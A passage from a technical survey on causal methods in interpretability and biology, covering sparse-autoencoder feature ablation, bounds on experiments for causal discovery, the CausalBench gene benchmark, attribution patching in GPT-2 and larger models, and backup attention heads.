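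Cho and colleagues attribute this difference to how the SAEs were trained. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the difference may come from the models themselves. Gemma-3-1B with GemmaScope reached 91%, not far below the LlamaScope figures. Comparing two kinds of SAE on the same Gemma models gives better evidence. For the same words, features from one kind had larger effects on later layers than features from the other. So even when two SAEs each have a feature for the same word, the model may depend on one feature more than the other.

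Ablating features one at a time can also miss features that matter together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features in a small language model. The model still worked when they suppressed any one of them, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text. They also steered along features that looked like "AI self-disclaimer" features, judging by the texts that activated them most. Steering produced a contemplative voice in one model and text written as "we" in another. The label described when the features were active but was a poor guide to their effects.

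A learned feature can match a true feature's direction perfectly and still have no causal role, because it may never become active when the true feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) considers this problem for SAEs in a setting where the true features are known. It proposes ablating the learned feature and dividing the drop in its target by the average change in all the other features. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affects the target no more than it affects the other features on average.

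### Three levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's three layers of seeing, doing and imagining to claims about networks, under the names association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Someone can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
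| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Editing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

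Guo and colleagues' probes provide associational evidence, and their steering and ablation results provide interventional evidence. Joshi and colleagues place ordinary patching at the intervention level too, and argue that a counterfactual claim also needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed.

This seems too strict for a single activation. A network has no noise of its own, so rerunning a prompt with one activation changed shows what would have happened on that prompt. For a concept, such as whether the model recognises a request as harmful, researchers can't calculate what would have happened without knowing which activations carry the concept and what else would change with it.

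In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues measured how often papers make claims at a higher level than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned a level to each claim's wording and to the method behind it. For example, linear probing counted as association and ablation as intervention, while words such as "encodes" or "the circuit" counted as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher level than their method, 23 of them by two levels. The average rate was highest, at 64%, in papers that look for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task.

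There are several reasons to treat these figures with caution:

- The coding ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Reclassifying 12 claims that depended only on conventional phrasing lowered the rate to 47%.
- Seven language models repeated the classification, and their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 itself gave 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.
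- The researchers arranged checks against the original papers for only 12 of the 50.
- The word "encodes" counts as counterfactual in the coding rules but as associational in the checklist that the same paper offers to practitioners.

Joshi and colleagues warn against using the rate as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. The study measures how a reader might interpret the wording, and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode something.

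### A causal graph fitted to recordings

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, go beyond ranking features and try to learn how they influence one another. They averaged the activations at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium over each prompt and trained an SAE with 256 features, 13 of which are active on any prompt. They did this separately for three reasoning benchmarks, with 300 examples each. They then took the 64 features that were active most often and fitted a linear model

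C ≈ CW

where each row of C lists the feature strengths on one prompt and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from feature i to feature j. Penalties kept most of the weights near zero and discouraged cycles. The resulting graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

These graphs summarise which features vary together on these prompts, and the direction of each arrow depends on the assumptions of the fitting method. The arrows can't represent direct influences inside GPT-2, because all the features come from layer 12, and activations in the same layer don't affect one another within a run. Correlations among the features must therefore come from the prompt and the earlier layers, which are common causes that the graphs leave out.

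Meherab and colleagues then test the graph with what they describe as interventions. They set a feature to zero and measure the change in the features its arrows point to. They do this for 20 features with many outgoing arrows and for 20 random ones, then divide the first group's effect by the second's. The ratio averages 5.65, compared with 1.03 when both groups are random and 2.48 when they rank features by how active they are.

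But this test takes place inside the fitted linear model. The model predicts feature j as the sum of cᵢWᵢⱼ over all features i, so setting cᵢ to zero changes the prediction by exactly cᵢWᵢⱼ. The score depends only on the fitted weights and the recorded activity, and GPT-2 never runs with a feature removed. A high score means that features with many arrows have larger predicted effects in the fitted model than random features do, not that ablating them would change anything in GPT-2.

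Even as a comparison within the fitted model, the score is hard to interpret. Random features often have no outgoing arrows and hence no effect, which pushes many ratios up to the cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues therefore regard the average as a lower bound, but they acknowledge that drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows would be cleaner. They also used the same 300 examples to fit each graph and to test it. To test for real influence, they would have to ablate a feature in GPT-2 itself and measure the change in later layers' features or in the model's answer.

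## How many experiments settle the graph

Finding out whether one gene or feature influences another usually requires interventions, which take time and money. In work first presented in 2005, Eberhardt and colleagues calculated how many experiments are sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to find the causal graph of any N measured variables. In each experiment, the experimenter chooses a set of variables, gives each of them random values independent of everything else, and observes the rest. This perfect intervention cuts every arrow into the randomised variables.

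### Two tests for every pair

For any two variables X and Y, an experiment is one of three things:

- a **directional test** if it randomises exactly one of them
- an **adjacency test** if it randomises neither
- a **zero-information test** if it randomises both, since this cuts any arrow between them

Suppose the experimenter randomises X. If X directly influences Y, the two are dependent whatever other variables are held fixed. If they are independent, there may be no arrow between them, or an arrow from Y to X that the experiment has cut. An adjacency test shows whether there is an arrow, but in the worst case doesn't show which way it points.

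| True relation | X randomised | Y randomised | Neither randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Dependent | Independent | Dependent |
| Y → X | Independent | Dependent | Dependent |
| No arrow | Independent | Independent | Independent |

Each column's test separates one row from the other two, so no single test is always enough, but any two different tests are. Each pair therefore needs either a directional test each way or one directional test and one adjacency test.

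### One variable at a time

If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for a graph of N variables, where N is at least three. The experimenter randomises each variable except the last, one at a time. Any two of the randomised variables get a directional test each way. A pair that includes the last variable gets one directional test, when the experimenter randomises the other variable in the pair, and an adjacency test whenever the experimenter randomises a third variable.

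An unlucky experimenter can't manage with fewer experiments. Take eight variables, A to H, with an arrow from each letter to every later one. If the experimenter starts with H, no other variable responds, which shows that H comes last but not how the other seven are ordered. After five more experiments, on G, F, E, D and C in turn, the direction of the arrow between A and B is still unknown, and it takes a seventh experiment to settle it. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results doesn't prevent this, because those results don't show which remaining variable comes first.

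### Many variables at once

Randomising several variables together reduces the number of experiments dramatically. Give each of the eight variables a different three-digit binary label, and let each digit determine whether the variable is randomised in the corresponding experiment:

| Variable | Label | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000 | Observed | Observed | Observed |
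| B | 001 | Observed | Observed | Randomised |
| C | 010 | Observed | Randomised | Observed |
| D | 011 | Observed | Randomised | Randomised |
| E | 100 | Randomised | Observed | Observed |
| F | 101 | Randomised | Observed | Randomised |
| G | 110 | Randomised | Randomised | Observed |
| H | 111 | Randomised | Randomised | Randomised |

Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so every pair gets a directional test. A passive run, in which the experimenter randomises nothing, then gives every pair an adjacency test. That makes four runs, compared with seven when randomising one variable at a time.

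The passive run is necessary only because of H. All three experiments randomise H, so an experimenter who sees no response in A can't tell whether there is an arrow from A to H or no arrow between them. Without H, the three experiments alone would settle the graph of the other seven variables.

Every variable needs its own label, because no experiment can test the direction between two variables that share one. K experiments provide only 2ᴷ different labels. Eberhardt and colleagues show that log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are sufficient for N variables and, in the worst case, necessary. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments, compared with 999 if each experiment intervenes on only one variable.

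This reduces the number of experiments but not the number of variables we must be able to manipulate. Only one variable can have the all-zero label, so the other 999 are each randomised at least once. Each of the ten experiments randomises almost 500 variables, for a total of about 4,900 randomisations. In the worst case, then, nearly every variable must be the target of an intervention, but a single experiment can intervene on many of them at once.

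### A cap on simultaneous interventions

Randomising 500 genes in one cell is not realistic, so Eberhardt and colleagues also considered a cap of k variables per experiment, with k less than half of N. Their formula is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂(k)

For 1,024 variables and a cap of 32, this gives 31 + 80 = 111 experiments. Dividing the variables into 32 blocks of 32 and randomising 31 of the blocks in turn settles every pair in different blocks. Five experiments based on binary labels then settle the pairs within a block. Each randomises half a block, so two blocks can share an experiment under the cap, and the 32 blocks need 16 × 5 = 80.

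*Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013) used better bounds from an older branch of combinatorics to show that 62 experiments are enough in the worst case. Eberhardt and colleagues had thought that 111 were necessary. One design with 62 experiments arranges the variables in a square with 32 rows and 32 columns, then randomises 31 of the rows and 31 of the columns, one row or column per experiment. Any two variables differ in their row or their column, so some experiment randomises one without the other. Many other experiments randomise neither, which provides the adjacency test. The improvement comes from the second stage, where a column takes one variable from every block instead of half the variables from two blocks.

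### What the counts assume

The bounds of Eberhardt and colleagues depend on three main assumptions:

- **No hidden common causes.** Nothing unmeasured influences two of the variables.
- **No feedback.** No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.
- **Perfect independence information.** The experimenter knows exactly which independences hold in each experiment, and these are the ones the graph implies. This requires unlimited data and faithfulness.

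The first assumption makes adjacency tests informative. In model C from earlier, X and Y are related only through a hidden common cause. An adjacency test detects a dependence between them, but randomising X removes it, so the table above wrongly indicates an arrow from Y to X. Randomising Y as well would reveal the mistake.

An experimenter who allows for hidden common causes therefore needs directional tests both ways for every pair of variables. Hyttinen and colleagues report that if the equations are linear, such tests are enough to find the graph without assuming faithfulness or ruling out feedback or hidden common causes. This takes few extra experiments. In each pair, each label must now have a 1 somewhere that the other has a 0, and different labels with the same number of 1s always meet this condition. There are 1,716 thirteen-digit labels with six 1s, so 13 experiments, rather than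 10, are enough for 1,000 variables. If each experiment intervenes on only one variable, the number rises from 999 to 1,000. These counts apply to directly measurable variables, and hidden variables have different bounds.

### Why most graphs need fewer

The worst case is a complete graph, where observation orients no edges and experiments must orient them all. When some edges are missing, colliders orient some of the others, and one experiment can orient edges far from the variable it randomises.

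In the mouse family, observational data left only two edges undirected, the ones between the genetic modification and each parent's weight. Five variables require at most four single-variable experiments, but here randomising the modification settles both edges at once. Randomising the father's weight would settle only one.

A chain shows how much the order of experiments can matter. Suppose observation has shown that 1,000 variables form a chain without colliders, so all arrows point away from a single starting variable. The experimenter randomises the middle variable. If both neighbours respond, it is the starting variable. If only the left neighbour responds, the starting variable is on the right, and every arrow to the left of the middle is settled. Repeating this on the middle of the remaining stretch halves it each time, so nine experiments are always enough. If the experimenter may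 randomise many variables at once, a single experiment on every second variable settles the whole chain, because each edge then has exactly one randomised end.

*Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) describes a general result for adaptive designs, in which each experiment depends on the results so far. Given observational data, an adaptive search needs at most about log N times as many single-variable experiments as the minimum needed to confirm a correct guess of the graph. Confirming a graph requires randomising at least one end of every "covered" edge, meaning an edge whose two variables have the same causes apart from each other. The mouse family has two covered edges, both attached to the modification, so the minimum is one. In a complete graph, the covered edges join neighbours in the causal order, so the minimum is half of N, rounded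 down, which is 500 experiments for 1,000 variables.

On complete graphs, adaptive designs that choose each experiment by fixed rules can't improve on binary labels in the worst case. Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* for any cap on the number of randomised variables. If the experiments are chosen partly by chance, the expected number of experiments grows only as log log N, according to *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery*.

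A complete graph on 1,000 variables illustrates the reason. Suppose the first experiment randomises about half the variables, chosen by coin flips. The order of two variables on the same side of the split remains unknown only if no variable from the other side comes between them in the causal order. The longest such run is typically about ten variables, and four more experiments with binary labels can sort all the runs at the same time, for a total of about five experiments instead of ten. Choosing variables at random helps much less when each experiment can randomise only one, since Shanmugam and colleagues show that any method has to randomise at least half the variables to identify a complete graph.

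Random graphs may be closer to typical cases. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2022) notes that the worst-case bounds usually come from complete graphs and cites earlier work showing that Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each possible edge is equally likely to be present, are easy to orient.

*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies interventions on single variables chosen at random, with some variables left untested. The analysis allows for hidden common causes and assumes that each intervention detectably changes the variables it affects. The expected share of edges with the wrong direction falls towards zero as dense graphs grow, but the bound on this share stays constant for sparse graphs. However, the method doesn't use conditional independences, which orient many edges in sparse graphs.

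A small share of undirected edges can still be many edges. Suppose an experimenter randomly picks half of the 1,000 variables in a complete graph and randomises them one at a time. On average, about 500 of the 499,500 edges remain undirected. That is one edge in a thousand, which is good enough for many purposes, but the experimenter hasn't identified the graph.

### Gene data and the gap between theory and practice

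Biologists can now run interventions on this scale. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two large experiments on human cells, one with the leukaemia cell line K562 and the other with the retinal cell line RPE1. The experiments used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to suppress one gene at a time, 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1. Each dataset has about 160,000 cells, including roughly 11,000 with no gene suppressed.

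Nobody knows the true graph, so the benchmark's main scores use cells that the methods haven't seen. For every predicted arrow from gene A to gene B, the first score measures how far the distribution of B's activity shifts when A is suppressed. It averages these shifts, so a higher score means stronger effects. The second score is how often B changes when A is suppressed, among pairs with no predicted path from A to B.

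Methods that used the interventional data did no better than methods that used only observational data. GES searches for the graph that best fits observational data, and GIES, its extension to interventions, didn't outperform it on either cell line. The top-ranked method on K562 was GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from all the others and isn't based on causal theory. No interventional method improved by 10% on both cell lines when it had data for all the suppressed genes instead of 25% of them.

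A shortage of experiments can't easily explain this, because suppressing every gene in turn takes more experiments than the N − 1 bound requires. But the bound's assumptions are doubtful here. Genes have feedback loops, and Chevalley and colleagues note that there may be hidden common causes. Suppressing a gene also differs from randomising it, as Eberhardt and colleagues had pointed out. So the data may not determine the graph even in principle. Most of the methods were also too computationally demanding to run on all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and ran these methods on each group separately, which turns genes in other groups into hidden common causes.

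A contest in 2023 showed that at least part of the problem was the methods. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, compared the entries with older methods on the same data. The table gives the average shift for two older interventional methods, GIES and DCDI-G, and two of the entries:

| Method | K562, 25% of interventions | K562, all | RPE1, 25% of interventions | RPE1, all |
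|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIES | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.150 | 0.143 |
| DCDI-G | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.188 |
| SparseRC | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.241 | 0.318 |
| MeanDifference, 1,000 arrows | 0.401 | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.712 |

MeanDifference calculates how much each gene's average activity changes when another gene is suppressed, and draws arrows for the 1,000 largest changes. This is close to what the benchmark measures, so a high score mostly shows that the same effects appear in new cells. Some of the gain from extra interventions is also nearly automatic, because the 1,000 largest changes will be larger when there are four times as many to choose from.

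MeanDifference also can't separate direct effects from indirect ones. If A influences B and B influences C, suppressing A changes C, and the method may draw an arrow from A to C that isn't in the graph. The benchmark's score would not penalise this. SparseRC's gain was smaller, but it is better evidence that interventions can help find a graph, because SparseRC fits one acyclic graph to all the genes and removes the arrows into a gene in the cells where that gene was suppressed. It assumes that effects are linear and that only a few genes set off the activity in each cell.

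*When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) examines why causal methods have given weak results. It uses simulated cells with 25 genes and a known graph, and introduces one difficulty at a time. On clean data, the best causal methods scored above 0.94 out of 1 at finding which genes were connected. Under heavy dropout, where the measurement wrongly records many active genes as zero, plain correlation beat all of them. With hidden common causes, all the methods scored similarly. The simulations cover only methods that use observational data, so they help to explain why causal methods lose their advantage but don't show how much of it interventions would restore.

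Newer algorithms have removed some of the computational obstacles. *PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) handles thousands of variables by sampling an order for them and then deciding which forward arrows to keep, so it never considers a graph with a cycle. When it scores a graph against an experiment, it leaves out the variables that were intervened on, because their usual causes no longer determine them. It matched or exceeded the best existing methods on protein-signalling data and large gene-perturbation benchmarks. It still assumes no hidden common causes, and it returns one graph from the equivalence class that the interventions leave open.

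## What interventions cost inside a network

Intervening in a neural network mostly takes computing time. Researchers can set an activation in one run of the network, without the laboratory work needed to suppress a gene. Their purpose is usually different too, because they already know which components feed into which. They intervene to find out which ones matter for a particular behaviour, and by how much.

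### One patching experiment

A standard test case is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Asiaee measures this behaviour as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To test one head on one prompt, an experimenter takes four steps:

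1. Run the model on the intact prompt, store the output of every head, and record the logit difference, g_clean.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, for example one in which Mary gives the drink, and record g_corr.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's output with the stored one, and record g_patch.
4. Calculate the share of the behaviour that comes back, (g_patch − g_corr) / (g_clean − g_corr).

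If the three logit differences are 3, −3 and −1.5, patching the head recovers a quarter of the behaviour. The first two runs can be reused for every head, but each head needs its own patched run. Testing all 144 heads on 100 prompts takes 14,400 patched runs, and testing all 10,296 pairs of heads takes 1,029,600.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B on one GPU in about 125 seconds per prompt, or 8.7 milliseconds per neuron. The table applies that speed to GPT-2 small and to a dictionary of 16,384 features at each of 26 layers. These estimates are rough, since GPT-2 small is much smaller and should run faster.

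| Patched at one time | Possibilities | Patched runs, 100 prompts | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 144 | 14,400 | 2 minutes |
| Two heads | 10,296 | 1,029,600 | 2.5 hours |
| One feature | 425,984 | 42.6 million | 4.3 days |
| Two features | 90.7 billion | 9.07 trillion | 2,500 years |

Intervening once on each component is therefore feasible for a single behaviour, even with a large dictionary. Ablation can require fewer interventions, because removing an inactive feature has no effect. If 100 features are active in each of 26 layers at each token of a 15-token prompt, at most 39,000 of the 425,984 features need testing. Testing combinations is the obstacle, because even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets.

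### How many prompts are enough

Using 100 prompts was an arbitrary choice. Asiaee gives a formula for the number n that guarantees an average score within ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ, provided the score lies between 0 and 1 and the prompts are a random sample:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives 738 prompts. With only 100 prompts, the guaranteed margin is 0.14.

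Scanning many components and reporting the best one requires more prompts, because the best score may be partly due to luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of components, which raises the requirement to 1,732 prompts for 144 heads and 3,331 for the 425,984 features. The number of prompts grows slowly with the number of components, but every feature needs a run on every prompt, so the feature scan now takes 1.4 billion runs, or more than four months at the speed above.

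The formula also assumes the experimenter fixes n in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good needs a different guarantee. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. A simple version needed 1,875 prompts to establish that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90% of the name-completion behaviour, while a version that uses the low variation between prompts needed 102.

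### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with the straight-line (first-order Taylor) estimate that outperformed probes in the SAE experiments of Guo and colleagues. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write a for a component's activation on one input, a + δ for its activation on the other, and M for the output measure. The true effect of the patch and its estimate are

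M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇ₐM · δ

For each prompt, two forward passes give δ for every component and one backward pass gives every gradient, so 100 prompts take 300 passes whether there are 144 components or 425,984. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that the estimate took 0.29 seconds per layer instead of 125 seconds.

The leading error for an edit δ is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Halving the edit halves the estimate but divides this error by four. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the edit is large or the response bends sharply.

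Attention weights are a nonlinear function of the scores, so a gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect can be far off. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score exceeds the second's by 10. The first token then gets a weight of 0.99995. At this point the weight is saturated, so small changes in the scores barely affect it and the gradient is almost zero. If a patch lowers the difference by 20, the estimated drop in the weight is 0.0009, but the actual drop is 0.9999.

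The same happens at the other end of the range. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows, to first order, that a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about ln(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, this is a rise of 6.9, which takes the weight to about 0.5, whereas the gradient predicts an increase of 0.007.

Some estimates of intervention effects have large errors. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimates for the connections between components explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about double the real effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and real effects (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots.

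### Correcting the estimate

The first refinement addresses saturation. *AtP* (2024) describes a method, AtP\*, that recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the network. AtP\* finds many of the components that plain attribution patching misses, especially among the queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention weights.

Integrated gradients, a more general approach, averages the gradient at several points between a and a + δ. It is slow when it treats each head separately, and Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

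Their own method adds the missing term ½δᵀHδ, which takes one extra backward pass. For large edits, it splits the path into several steps and corrects each one. At the same model sizes, the one-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
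|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Too slow |

The single correction makes Pythia's estimates worse because the edits are so large that the added term overshoots. On the factual tasks, two different stepping methods both leave an error of about 41% on Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that something other than curvature causes most of it. Adding up the slope along the whole path gives the exact effect, so an error from curvature should shrink towards zero as the steps get finer.

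Corrections to attribution patching can change which components are included in a circuit. The twelfth head in GPT-2's fifth layer ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moves it up to 12th.

### What to patch first

Zhang and Wang note that automated circuit discovery tools work from rankings of individual components. An obvious way to order the exact interventions is to estimate every effect with gradients, then patch the components with the largest estimates first.

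Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured how long this takes for the neurons of Gemma-2-9B. On the name-completion task, the gradient estimates already had a total error of about 1.5% of the total effect. This is far below the errors in the table, partly because the measure is different and partly because patching a neuron is a smaller edit than patching a head. Reducing the error below 1% required patching 2,416 neurons per layer, which took 16.4 seconds.

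The method reached 0.94% in 2.1 seconds with 256 exact patches. It uses 64 of them on neurons from across the whole ranking and calculates the median error of their estimates. It then adds this median to the estimate of every neuron it hasn't patched, and uses the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. This works because errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. For subject-verb agreement, though, patching the top 32 neurons was enough to get below 1% and took a third of the time, and on factual recall the new method got no lower than 1.2%.

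Exact patches are therefore useful beyond the components they test. But even perfect single effects can give a misleading picture of the network.

### Components that cover for one another

Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, max(a, b), and both are 1 on the intact prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Removed from the intact run | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| a | 1 |
| b | 1 |
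| Both | 0 |

Ablating either component alone doesn't change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the two of them. A search that ablates components one at a time, and leaves each one out if the output doesn't change, will drop whichever of the two it tries first and keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of the search.

Patching in the other direction gives a different result. Restoring either a or b alone in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. If the output were the smaller of the two activations, removing either one would have the full effect, and restoring either one alone would have none.

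Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two directions differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. In the max example, this term is −1. When they ranked attention heads in both directions, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the paired prompts differ by one word, and 0.15 for name completion in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differ more.

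The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name, but researchers studying this circuit in 2023 found eight others that compensate when those three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three heads changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A high recovery score also can't show whether backups exist. In Asiaee's test, the three heads alone recovered 96% of the behaviour.

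In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. Later work traced part of the effect to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and can enlarge the remaining contributions when one disappears.

Gong and colleagues find backup heads with fewer runs than testing every pair would take. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the three name-movers in place and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much removing the name-movers increases the effect. For 141 candidates this takes 284 runs per prompt, including two shared baselines. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by single ablations. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage,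 so the method responds to the particular heads removed. It requires knowing the primary heads beforehand.

They also prove that no score based on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can always detect a backup. In the max example, if b is 0.9 instead of 1, neither changing b slightly nor removing it affects the output, so b looks just like a component that the output ignores. But once a is gone, removing b lowers the output by 0.9.

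Researchers disagree about how the compensation works. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from components that already oppose the answer in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the answer, these components oppose it less, so the answer recovers some of its lost strength without any dormant component taking over. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives evidence for both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. As the first ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one, the backup response grew, while the heads that suppress copying lost nearly all their effect.

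Opposition also helps explain a strange result in GPT-2 small. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their values from another prompt, the logit difference fell by 3.68. It fell by more when they replaced only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any algorithm can always find the right combination quickly. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) consider a function of d true-or-false variables. Given a value for each variable, they look for a small set of variables that, when held at those values, keeps the function's output the same with at least a chosen probability while the others vary randomly.

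Deciding whether a set of at most k variables is sufficient is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much harder. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero, where d is the total number of variables. Taking all d variables is always within a factor of d, so a fast algorithm can guarantee little improvement on that.

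The theorem is about inputs, but the same difficulty applies to components, because a network can copy its inputs into its first hidden layer. Finding the smallest set of that layer's activations to hold fixed while randomising the rest is then the same problem as for the inputs.

This worst-case result means that a fast search that works on every network would have to meet a weaker goal than finding the smallest circuit, or return a circuit without a guarantee. It doesn't show that circuits in trained language models are hard to find, and it doesn't affect single interventions, which take one run per component.

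### Changing half the components at once

Randomising many variables in each experiment reduces the number of experiments needed to find a causal graph over N variables to about log₂(N) + 1 in the worst case, which is eight for 144 heads. But that bound assumes unlimited data from each experiment, and it covers only finding which variables affect which. Measuring the sizes of 144 effects on one prompt generally takes at least 144 runs, even if the effects add up, because each run gives only one number.

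Removing heads in groups can reduce the number of runs needed if few heads matter. Suppose exactly one does, and each head has a different eight-digit binary label. As in the design for causal graphs, each digit determines whether the head is removed in the corresponding one of eight runs. The experimenter can then work out the important head's label from the runs in which the output falls.

This scheme fails when heads back each other up. If the heads labelled 00000110 and 00000011 can each compensate for the loss of the other, the output falls only in the seventh run, when both are missing. The result then points to the head labelled 00000010, which may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

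Repeatedly removing a random half of the components is more robust. In the max example, removing a has no effect when b is present and the full effect when b is absent, so its average effect is ½, compared with zero for an irrelevant component. Removing random groups can therefore reveal backups that single ablations miss. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) treats such group interventions, single patches and gradients as measurements that a researcher can choose between and combine.

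Changing many components at once makes it harder to measure the effect of any one of them, because the others add noise. Zhang, Zheng and Wang nudged every head of Qwen3-8B in a random direction at once to estimate the curvature of the response to each head. For a typical head, the noise in one probe was about 6 times the curvature when they nudged 32 heads, and 77 times when they nudged all 1,152. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of probes, so bringing it down to the size of the curvature for all 1,152 heads would take about 6,000 probes. Each probe took as long as about 15 exact patches, so 6,000 probes would take as long as about 90,000 patches, while patching every head once takes only 1,152.

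Pooling the probes across prompts made them more useful. The researchers ran 400 probes over 50 prompts to learn which heads tend to have large errors, then used this to choose what to patch on later prompts. On factual recall, this cut the remaining error by 31% to 35% for the same compute, provided they patched 128 heads per prompt and averaged the probes' compute over 10,000 prompts. With 16 patches per prompt, the error went up.

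Those probes made only tiny changes, whereas replacing half the components may put the network into states it never reaches on real inputs. The size of the change mattered in Asiaee's tests on a small classifier of handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified a hidden layer from 512 neurons to 256, then swapped activations between pairs of images in both the original and the simplified network. When each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network gave the same answer as the original in 99% of trials. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. About half of the retained activations then came from each image, so the lower figure may partly reflect how the networks handle mixtures that no single image would produce.

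## Why observation alone does not find hidden variables

Patching or ablating a component requires choosing it first, but a neuron, attention head or SAE feature might not correspond to a single concept. Causal representation learning has to recover the hidden variables Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ), their causal graph and the mixing function g from the measured data X = g(Z).

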